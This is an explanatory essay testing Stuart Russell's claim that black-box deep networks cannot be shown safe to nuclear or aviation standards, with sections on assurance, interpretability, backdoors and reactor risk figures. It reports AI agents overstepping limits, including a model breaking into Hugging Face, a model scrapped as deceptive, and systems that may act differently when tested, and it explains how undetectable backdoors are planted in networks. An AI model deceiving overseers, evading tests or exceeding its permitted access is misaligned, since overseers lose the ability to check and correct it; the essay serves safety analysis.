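# Can black-box deep learning meet the safety standards of nuclear power and aviation?

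## The claim that opaque AI systems cannot be shown to be safe enough

Several well-known AI researchers argue that nobody can show today's most capable AI systems to be safe enough, because nobody understands how those systems work inside. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made this argument in December 2024 as one of seven graders for the *AI Safety Index* (2024). The index scores six AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Russell said the companies do a lot of work in the name of safety, but none of it provides a "quantitative guarantee of safety". He did not think such a guarantee looked possible for giant black boxes trained on enormous amounts of data. "It's possible that the current technology direction can never support the necessary safety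 guarantees," he added, in which case it is a dead end.

Russell usually compares AI with nuclear power and aviation. Before a reactor runs or an airliner carries passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that a disaster is very unlikely, and Russell wants AI developers to meet the same requirement. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, hold closely related views.

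### How engineers train a deep network

A deep neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that represent an image or text, multiplies them by other numbers called parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, using its own parameters. Engineers choose the shape of this calculation, such as the number of layers, but not the parameters. The ChatGPT of 2023 had 175 billion parameters, according to Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*.

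Training sets the parameters. For a language model the basic task is to predict the next word. A training program feeds the network a stretch of real text, say one that breaks off after "happy", and the network outputs a probability for every word that might follow. Suppose the text really continues with "birthday" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2. The program computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability, here −ln 0.2 or about 1.6. It then works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and moves every parameter a tiny step in the direction that lowers it:

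$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L is the penalty, ∇L is the list of slopes of the penalty with respect to each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the step raises the probability of "birthday" to 0.25, the penalty falls to about 1.4. The program repeats this process on many pieces of text at a time, and Russell estimates the total at quintillions of small adjustments or more.

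Companies then adjust the same parameters further by training the network on conversations they pay people to write. They also have people rank the network's answers and use the rankings to guide more adjustments. Russell told the Senate that this last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, made racist remarks and dangerous advice rarer in ChatGPT but did not eliminate them.

Nobody writes down the rules that the network follows. For most of the tasks in question nobody could, because no programmer knows how to state in code, for example, what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Even where the rule is easy to state, the network is not given it. In the game of Go, stones of one colour form a group if they connect through neighbouring points. Russell said at a Paris event that this rule takes two lines of Python, according to Bello's (2024) transcript, *Paris AI Safety Breakfast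 #1*. A network trained on Go ends up with whatever parameters lowered the penalty. They may amount to the rule, or to a patchwork that matches the rule on the positions in the training data and fails elsewhere. Anyone with the file can look at the parameters, but cannot tell from them which it is. Russell calls deep networks black boxes in this sense.

AI does not have to work this way. Russell told the senators that for most of the field's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically and put the parts together, much as aeronautical or nuclear engineers do. Some systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the human world champion at Go, uses a conventional search to explore a tree of future moves and deep networks to choose branches and judge positions.

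### What it takes to show that something is safe

In engineering, assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. In Russell's example of a tall building, someone has calculated the loads and wind speeds the structure can resist before 500 people take the lift to the 63rd floor. Confidence in the building comes from these calculations, which another engineer can redo, rather than from the fact that it has stood so far.

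A common way to set out such reasons is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. A safety case for the tower might begin with the claim that it will stand in any wind up to a certain speed. Narrower claims about the strength of the steel and the local weather would support that claim, and test results and records would support the narrower claims. Someone who doubts the conclusion can check each claim and its evidence for weaknesses.

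Claims about AI often skip steps between the evidence and the conclusion. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an undated essay on assurance, describes a charity that gives an AI agent access to its donor records and tells it to keep them confidential. The charity runs 10,000 tests and sees no leak. It can truthfully say that the agent passed, but the results don't settle whether the agent will keep the records confidential in daily use, which may differ from the tests. The claim that the agent cannot leak is of a different kind, and no number of clean tests will establish it.

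Assurance also needs a stated requirement, which is hard to provide for AI. Ladkin's *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"* (2024), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, praises Russell as a commentator on safety, but takes the word to cover all the social implications of AI, including military uses. Functional safety, which the engineers on that list work on, is much narrower. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with Handelsblatt, Russell said that AI companies must prove their systems safe and useful to people. He then acknowledged that "safe" is hard to define for AI, but fairly easy to define for an aircraft.

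### The argument in premises

Russell has not published the argument as a numbered list, but his statements contain all the steps:

1. Whoever makes a product that could kill many people must show, before anyone uses it, that it meets a risk threshold, meaning a stated maximum probability or frequency of a given harm.
2. Advanced AI could do at least as much harm as such products.
3. To show that a system meets a very low threshold, its maker needs either to understand how it works or to do more testing than is possible.
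4. Nobody understands how deep networks work.
5. So nobody can show that advanced AI made of deep networks meets the threshold, and developers must build AI differently or supply proofs of its safety.

The demand for a risk threshold is partly a claim about what regulators already do, so it can be checked against the practice of nuclear and aviation regulators. The origin of their risk thresholds matters, but whether they apply them to software matters more. If regulators approve flight software by examining how engineers specified and checked it, without measuring a failure rate, then AI developers could ask for the same treatment. They would then have to explain what the equivalent of checking the code is for a system whose rules nobody wrote. Another reason to doubt the demand is that society lets surgeons and pilots work without proof that they will not fail.

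The evidence on the scale of the harm consists of expert judgement and a growing number of incidents. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could die as a result. Axios also observes that inside a lab a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Comparing the 10% with a reactor's failure probability is less informative about the size of the gap than it seems, because the reactor's figure is calculated from parts such as pipes and pumps while the 10% is a personal guess. But a company that can offer only a guess still has not met a safety threshold.

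Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* recounts how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in 2026. In November, Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) reported on a warning by Russell and pointed to agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic that had overstepped their limits. Such events are evidence that agents can exceed what people meant them to do, though they are still far from a reactor accident in the number of people harmed.

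The argument that low failure thresholds require understanding a system depends on how many failure-free trials it takes to support a claim about very rare failures, and on whether the trials resemble real use. Russell also argued in Paris that an AI system capable of long-term planning may work out that it is being tested and behave differently, so that clean results would not be a fair sample of its behaviour. He concluded that testing is the wrong way to think about the problem, and that mathematical guarantees can come only from understanding how a system operates. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment: Flying blind into the AI age*, start from a similar worry but call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. The premise also omits a possible option between understanding and testing. A safety case could rest mainly on barriers around a model, such as limits on what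 it can access, and need only modest claims about the model itself.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it, so it can test the premise that nobody understands deep networks. Partial success would not refute the premise outright, because understanding comes in degrees. The explanations matter for safety only if they are complete enough to support a claim that some behaviour will almost never occur.

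Proposals for provable safety and for AI made of well-understood components are relevant to the conclusion because they may give developers an alternative, if such designs could compete. The conclusion also omits the option of not deploying the system, which Russell accepts. He told the Senate "so be it" if a provider cannot show that its system meets the criteria.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

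A premise is missing between the last two steps. The fact that nobody understands deep networks now implies that developers must build AI differently only if nobody *will* understand them well enough or find another way to show that they are safe enough.

The argument has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that nobody has shown today's systems to be safe enough. An adequate safety case from one company would refute it for that company's system. The strong version is that nobody can show this for any system within the present paradigm of large trained networks. Because that claim covers all future research in the paradigm, including interpretability, establishing it would take something close to an impossibility proof. The opacity of today's systems gives some reason to believe the strong version, but falls well short of such a proof.

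If the maker has to prove that a product is safe, the weak claim is enough to keep it off the market. A government or company would need the strong claim to justify abandoning deep learning. Neither claim implies that the systems are dangerous, since a system can be safe without anyone having shown that it is.

### Russell's statements from 2023 to 2026

In his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell listed nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and, according to food safety experts, sandwiches as things that governments regulate with reasonable success. He argued that in each case the provider has to show that the product meets specified criteria before selling it. He conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the AI systems that threaten human existence, and that nobody could prescribe a safe template, as regulators can with standard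 reactor designs. Extending the reactor analogy, he wrote that after-the-fact methods such as human feedback were so porous that "they leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". Nearly all of this supports the weak claim, but one passage leans towards the strong one. In it, Russell saw no obvious fix at present for the problems that come from learning to imitate humans, short of giving up on large language models in their current form as a route to general-purpose AI.

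In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, Russell reduced the proposal to the principle that developers must rigorously demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Since "safe" was too vague to enforce, he proposed starting with proofs that a system will not cross certain "red lines", among them copying itself, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. He said that a system could respect all of these and still do harm. He also expected such rules to push developers into research on predictable and controllable AI. This is again the weak claim, because it leaves open whether deep learning could ever comply.

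Both Senate statements also express concern that nobody knows how to ensure with "absolute certainty" that very capable AI stays safe. No reactor or aircraft meets that standard, so the comparison with those industries is fairer if AI doesn't have to meet it either.

In May 2024 Russell compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear power at an event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *AI Governance Day* reports him saying that an aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can be sold and a medicine needs clinical trials, but that the opacity of deep learning makes such standards hard to apply to AI. By the same account, he blamed Chernobyl for wiping out the global nuclear industry despite all the effort that had gone into safety. ITU News' *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* reports that he told journalists before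 the event that technical standards should require mathematical proof that a system will not cross red lines. Saying that standards are hard to apply is weaker than saying that opaque systems cannot be shown to be safe enough, but a demand for mathematical proof comes close to ruling out deep learning in practice.

Russell (2024) makes the strong claim without hedging in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk from July of that year. He said companies complain that they cannot comply with rules requiring high-confidence statements about safety, but that this is because they chose a technology about which such statements are "impossible". He illustrated this with an alternative history of aviation, in which breeders raise ever larger birds until they can carry passengers, then apply to the Federal Aviation Administration for a certificate. The agency refuses because the birds keep eating the passengers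 or dropping them in the ocean.

Russell's story about the birds supports less than he wants it to. The agency rejects the birds because they repeatedly fail tests, and nobody needs to know how a bird works to see that. The strong claim concerns a harder case, which is whether a regulator could certify a breed that had carried millions of passengers without eating any. When Russell retold the story in Paris that summer, he drew the weaker conclusion that companies "can't provide any quantitative guarantees of safety". He offered only a guess that researchers would have to pursue other approaches, partly because present systems are opaque and support no argument for guaranteed safety.

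The December 2024 Index hedges the argument again. It states flatly only the weaker claim, that no current work gives a quantitative guarantee. It is more tentative about the stronger claim, saying that guarantees do not "seem" possible and that the technology may be a dead end.

Russell made a different and stronger claim when he commented on the next edition in July 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, he called for a "fundamental rethink" of AI safety and spoke of superintelligent systems "over which we will inevitably lose control". Neither version of the argument implies this forecast of disaster, because a system that has not been proven safe may still stay under control.

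Five months later he restated the weak claim with a numerical limit. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes him asking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he described as in line with the requirements for reactors. Companies instead admit to risks of one in ten or even one in three, he said, and can "neither justify nor improve those numbers". A numerical limit is a better demand than absolute certainty because a company could, at least in principle, meet it.

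The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, and reported reviewers' doubts about interpretability on the ground that "detection is not prevention". The graders were hardly neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several panellists, including Russell, share its concerns. Russell commented this time on companies' conduct, saying that those that once promised to release systems only with adequate safety measures now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His comment doesn't directly support either version of the claim, and he assumes that a system can sometimes be shown to be *unsafe*.

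A failed test is good evidence against an AI system, even when nobody understands how the system works. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive. Russell's reaction, quoted in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, was "I think it's about time". The problem he describes is how to show that a model that passes its tests is safe enough.

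### Where Bengio and Tegmark stand

Bengio and Russell testified at the same U.S. Senate hearing in July 2023, and *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) contains their prepared statements. The following year, they and Tegmark co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with other researchers. The paper proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, derived from a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier.

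Bengio also demands guarantees but attributes more of the danger to agency than Russell does. His proposed "Scientist AI" would still use large trained networks, but to estimate what is true, and it would have no goals of its own. Tegmark wants guarantees too and presses hardest for binding law, complaining in the December 2025 release that American AI companies face less regulation than restaurants. Unlike Russell, he sees trained networks as a source of useful algorithms, and he has worked on extracting these and rewriting them as ordinary code that a computer can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among the routes to safety by design. It can succeed only to the extent that researchers can work out what a network has learned.

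## What it means to call a neural network a black box

Russell told the Senate in 2023 that deep networks are black boxes because their internals are largely impossible to understand, "not because we cannot examine" them. Others who use the phrase may mean that a company keeps the network's parameters (weights) secret, that engineers cannot trace a written requirement to any part of the network, that they cannot predict how it will respond to a change or an unfamiliar input, or that it cannot accurately explain its own decisions. Some of these problems hinder assurance more than others.

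### Secret parameters and unreadable parameters

US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, writes that the tool's documentation suggests people could follow the formula if the company published it. Secrecy still does harm, because outsiders can't tell which errors in a defendant's data matter. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

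Secrecy prevents only people without access from assessing a system's safety. A company's word is not enough, but the company can show the file to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement.

Access to a network's parameters is little use if nobody can interpret them. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Its network takes in a greyscale picture of 128 pixels, passes it through layers of 16, 8 and 8 units, and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The network has only about 2,300 parameters, so someone could read every one of them and still not know which ones respond to the edge of the runway, or whether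 any do.

Unreadable parameters do not by themselves prevent assurance. The network's creators shrank the pictures so that they could analyse the network with Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks directly from their parameters, whether or not anyone understands them. People want to understand a system mainly because understanding normally lets them check its parts against a specification and predict its behaviour.

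### Requirements that engineers cannot trace

Aircraft engineers start with requirements for the whole aircraft and derive more detailed ones for each system and component. At every level, they explain why meeting the detailed requirements will satisfy the broader ones. In a hand-written runway program, one routine might find the painted centre line, another fit a straight line to it and a third calculate the angle, and a reviewer can ask what each routine is for.

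With a neural network, the chain of requirements stops early. Paul and colleagues could require the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but could not break that down into requirements for particular units or parameters. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links between levels as "broken", because the most detailed statement of what the network should do is the trained network itself.

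This blocks assurance under existing methods because the trace is part of the evidence. It shows that the engineers have implemented every requirement and that the software contains nothing with an unwanted effect. Tests can partly replace the trace in showing the first, but the second is harder to show. Paul and colleagues addressed it indirectly, by setting requirements for the training data and the equipment around the network. Their design has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight computer must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. That check would miss a mistake that all three networks made together. Paul and colleagues also leave open how to estimate the probability that a network will fail.

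Training data is a poor substitute for a specification. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that a dataset describes the problem incompletely at best.

### Changes and inputs with unpredictable effects

Russell told the senators that for most of AI's history, designers could usually predict whether a modification would improve a system. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how much that has changed. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Months later, staff traced the habit to a reward they had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of answers and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but during training the habit also spread to answers without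 it. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

Unlike the goblins, some side effects of training are harmful. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model trained to write insecure code also behaved in worrying ways on subjects unrelated to coding. Experts failed to predict this result in a preregistered survey, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

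Unfamiliar inputs cause similar trouble. A version of the runway network that had trained only on morning pictures had an average squared error of 2.3 on new morning pictures and 103 on night ones. Any engineer would expect the night result to be worse, but nobody could have read the size of the gap off the parameters. (The network is not random. It gives the same output every time it receives the same picture, but the only way to find out what that output will be is to run it.)

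Unpredictability blocks assurance because a safety claim covers inputs that the system has not yet received. It also undermines failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways a component can go wrong and trace the consequences of each. The FAA warns that a learned system's abnormal behaviour may not be "identifiable", so it suggests extensive stress testing. And if nobody can predict what retraining will change, evidence about one version is of little use for judging the next. The FAA therefore wants every retrained version to go through safety assurance again.

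Most of the difficulty in certification comes from the missing trace and the unpredictable behaviour. An FAA research plan likewise finds that current practice depends on detailed traceability and repeatable tests, which are not feasible for many AI technologies. Unreadable parameters matter because people think they cause both problems. Paul and colleagues attribute the missing trace to the black-box nature of networks, and Zhao and colleagues say the same property makes it hard to predict what a network will do with new data.

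The causal link is plausible but weaker than it sounds. Physicists fully understand how a double pendulum works but still cannot predict its swing for long. If researchers worked out what every unit in the runway network does, engineers would still have to show that those functions together produce safe steering. Conversely, a proof or a physical barrier might limit what a system can do without making it any easier to understand. Opacity in Russell's sense therefore supports his conclusion only through its effects on traceability and prediction.

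### Systems that describe their own reasons

A language model can look less opaque than COMPAS because it can give reasons for its decisions, but those reasons may not reflect how it made them. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and tells a clerk that the applicant's income was too low. Basic next-word training doesn't check that explanation against the calculation behind the rejection. The clerk can test it by raising the income and running the application again. If the model still rejects it, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

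This kind of opacity doesn't prevent assurance, since autopilots have never produced explanations of their actions either. The FAA requires the designer to show that a system is acceptable, and cautions pilots against treating AI as another human with whom they can "reason or negotiate". A model's false explanations of itself become a safety problem when a safety case relies on them, for example by using a monitor that reads the model's stated reasoning to catch bad intentions.

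### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes afterwards

Other methods try to explain a model from outside, typically by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first and presenting it as the explanation. Rudin argues that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, people wouldn't need the original. If the simpler model agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which ones.

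A simple model can closely match a black box's outputs and still misrepresent how it works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too, beyond the effects of age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. She makes a similar criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. In her example, the map that supposedly explains why a picture is classified as a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a transverse flute.

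Rudin would rather build models that people can follow from the start. A program called CORELS produced such a model for the same task as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age. She suggests a legal rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

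That rule would not affect large language models, because nobody has an interpretable model that can do the same work. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

Rudin's criticism of after-the-fact explanations applies more widely, but an explanation that "must be wrong" can still be useful. A structural engineer's model of a building is wrong too, because it leaves things out. The engineer knows roughly how large the errors are and adds a margin. An approximate explanation of a network could serve in a safety case if it came with a similar limit on its error for the behaviour that matters, but the explanations Rudin criticises have no such limit. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's own computations instead of imitating its outputs, so it need not repeat ProPublica's mistake, though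 its explanations can still be incomplete.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Full access to a network can also be useless because the trainer may have hidden something in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. Snoogle could sell this service to applicants.

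One way to plant such a backdoor in any classifier uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. Snoogle adds a signature checker that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's normal decision. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, nobody without the secret key can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even by studying the weights. But this construction isn't designed to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights, so the bank might discover the backdoor and still be unable to trigger it.

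Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone with all the weights and training data, though only in simple networks. One is the random Fourier feature network, which has a single hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. Hidden unit *i* computes cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where x is the input, gᵢ is the unit's list of random weights, bᵢ is a random offset, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The sign of a weighted sum of these cosines determines the network's yes-or-no output.

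Snoogle picks a secret list of numbers k and draws the weights so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then moves every cosine by about half a turn:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+k\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

Every unit changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to tell Snoogle's weights from truly random ones. This is a version of continuous learning with errors, which is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers is based on that lattice problem. A similar backdoor works for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The secrecy of this second backdoor depends on the difficulty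 of finding a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a random graph.

In these hidden versions, Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could choose the training data and the algorithm, demand proof that Snoogle had followed both, and still receive a backdoored network unless it also supplied or checked the random numbers. For these kinds of networks, an inspector who has only the weights and the data cannot reliably rule out a backdoor when the trainer is untrusted. Any efficient test that rejected the backdoored networks would also reject honestly trained ones, because it could not tell them apart. A regulator would need evidence about how the trainer made the network, including where the random numbers came from.

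The result concerns a trainer who chooses a key and plants it on purpose. It doesn't show that ordinary, honest training creates hidden flaws, or that accidental flaws are equally hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-feature constructions a proof of concept, because practical networks usually start from random weights and then change them through further training. They leave open whether the hidden backdoors could survive that training. When Russell cited the result to the Senate, he described it as a danger of having a third party train a network, which is the case it covers.

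Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. The attacker can install a secret trigger rule this way only if the training procedure can learn the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can then run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

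By the same reasoning, a fault that a network learns by accident from its labels probably lacks cryptographic protection. This lack of protection helps only after someone has noticed the fault, because the defender in Kaneko's proof starts with inputs that trigger the backdoor. An auditor who has never seen the network misbehave has no such inputs.

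## Where the numerical risk limits come from

In the statement that Cumming quotes, Russell says his limit on the yearly risk of losing control, one in a hundred million, is "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Nuclear regulators publish figures of this kind, but none of the main ones is that low, and most are not legal requirements.

### How engineers calculate the risk of a rare accident

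Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to work out a plant's accident rate by counting them. Engineers instead estimate this rate using probabilistic risk assessment. They start with parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count, and combine the failure rates of the parts along each path that leads to a disaster.

One of the main tools is the fault tree. The engineer starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a much simplified reactor overheats if it loses all electricity. Its connection to the grid fails once every ten years on average. Two diesel generators are then supposed to start. Either can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100. Both get their fuel through a single valve, which sticks shut one time in 10,000.

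Backup power fails if both generators fail or if the valve sticks. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and adds those of failures that are each enough alone (a good approximation when they are small). The yearly frequency of overheating is then

$$0.1 \times (0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.0001) = 0.00002$$

or once in 50,000 years.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of each generator's failures has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or a flood. The probability that both fail is then 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, and the reactor overheats about once in 8,500 years. That is six times as often as with independent failures, although each generator still fails one time in 100. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a single tsunami disabled almost all the emergency diesel generators.

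Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, trace the first formal risk analysis of this kind to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr in 1969. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put numbers on the risk from nuclear plants at three levels: damage to the core, escape of radiation from the containment building, and illness or death among the people exposed. The study left out several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distanced itself from the study in 1979 but kept its method.

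The results can shift a lot when engineers revise their inputs. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee, have the same design and owner. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group often critical of the nuclear industry, the first calculations rated an accident about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. Recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two.

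### What nuclear regulators ask for

In 1976, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety suggested to Congress that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. It defined a serious accident as one with consequences similar to those of a mid-sized airliner crash. The commission did not adopt official goals until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts the seven years of argument that followed the accident.

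The final policy, from 1986, sets limits relative to the other risks people face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add at most 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal is about 5 in 10 million a year. The cancer goal is about 2 in a million a year.

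These goals are awkward to apply to a particular plant because the result depends on the weather and on where people live. NRC staff therefore mostly use two limits on the reactor itself. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release less than once in 100,000. A large early release is a major escape of radiation before people nearby can leave. The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of once in a million reactor-years for any "large release". The staff spent years trying to define that term but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals.

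A US reactor has to comply with detailed regulations on design, construction and operation to get a licence, but it doesn't have to meet any of these numbers. The commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether the regulations are good enough. In 1990 it decided that the uncertainties in risk assessments were too large to turn the numbers into licensing standards.

The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in July 2026, sets two levels for the total yearly risk that accidents at a site will cause 100 or more deaths from radiation, including later deaths from cancer. The "basic safety level" is one in 100,000, and ONR considers any higher risk unacceptable. The "regulatory focus level" is one in 10 million, below which inspectors should stop asking for improvements.

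Earlier editions called such numbers targets. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) now calls them "risk indicators" and explains that the lower level is not a target for operators. The framework has no legal status, but the law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This may mean reducing risk well below the basic safety level or, at an old plant with no practicable improvements left, staying above it for a time.

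### Aviation's one in a billion

Airliner designers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Guidance from the FAA and its European counterpart derives this from the record of older aircraft, which had a serious accident about once per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, and the regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and shared the allowance equally among them:

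$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The European guidance admits that the figure of 100 is arbitrary.

The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and only just meets the limit for all 100 kinds would have a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophic system failure. Modern airliners do far better. Regulators don't apply the limit to software, which they approve by examining how engineers developed it.

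### Russell's number beside the official ones

| Official figure | Harm | Highest yearly risk | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US core damage benchmark | Severe damage to one reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| US large early release guideline | Major escape of radiation before evacuation | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| UK basic safety level | 100 or more deaths from accidents at one site | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
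| US large release guideline of 1986 | Major escape of radiation from one reactor | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| US prompt-death goal | Death of an average person living within a mile | 1 in 2 million | 50 |
| UK regulatory focus level | 100 or more deaths from accidents at one site | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The closest official figure is the UK regulatory focus level, which is ten times as high as Russell's limit. It is also a poor example of a "requirement", since it marks the point where the regulator stops paying close attention. The level that ONR expects sites to meet is 1,000 times as high as Russell's. One in a hundred million does appear in the NRC history, as a design target that Starr suggested in 1981 when he worked for the electricity industry's research institute. But Starr meant the risk of death to one person, and the commission never adopted it.

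Russell's comparison therefore overstates what regulators ask of a reactor by a factor of ten to 10,000. The gap widens when risk is counted worldwide, because reactor figures apply to a single reactor or site and the world has more than 400 reactors. If 400 of them each had a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a large release, the world could expect one about every 2,500 years. Russell doesn't say whether his limit applies to each company or to all of them together, but even if ten companies each just met it, a loss of control would be expected only once in ten million years.

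The limits differ in how much harm they allow. If losing control of AI killed all eight billion people, Russell's limit of a one in a hundred million risk per year would allow 80 expected deaths a year. A site at the UK regulatory focus level, with accidents that each killed 100 people, would cause 0.00001 expected deaths a year, so Russell's limit is eight million times as lax by this measure. For any one person, though, it is stricter than the American limit, which allows a resident near a reactor to face 50 times as much risk of prompt death from an accident there. The two comparisons give different results because a reactor accident cannot kill everyone at once.

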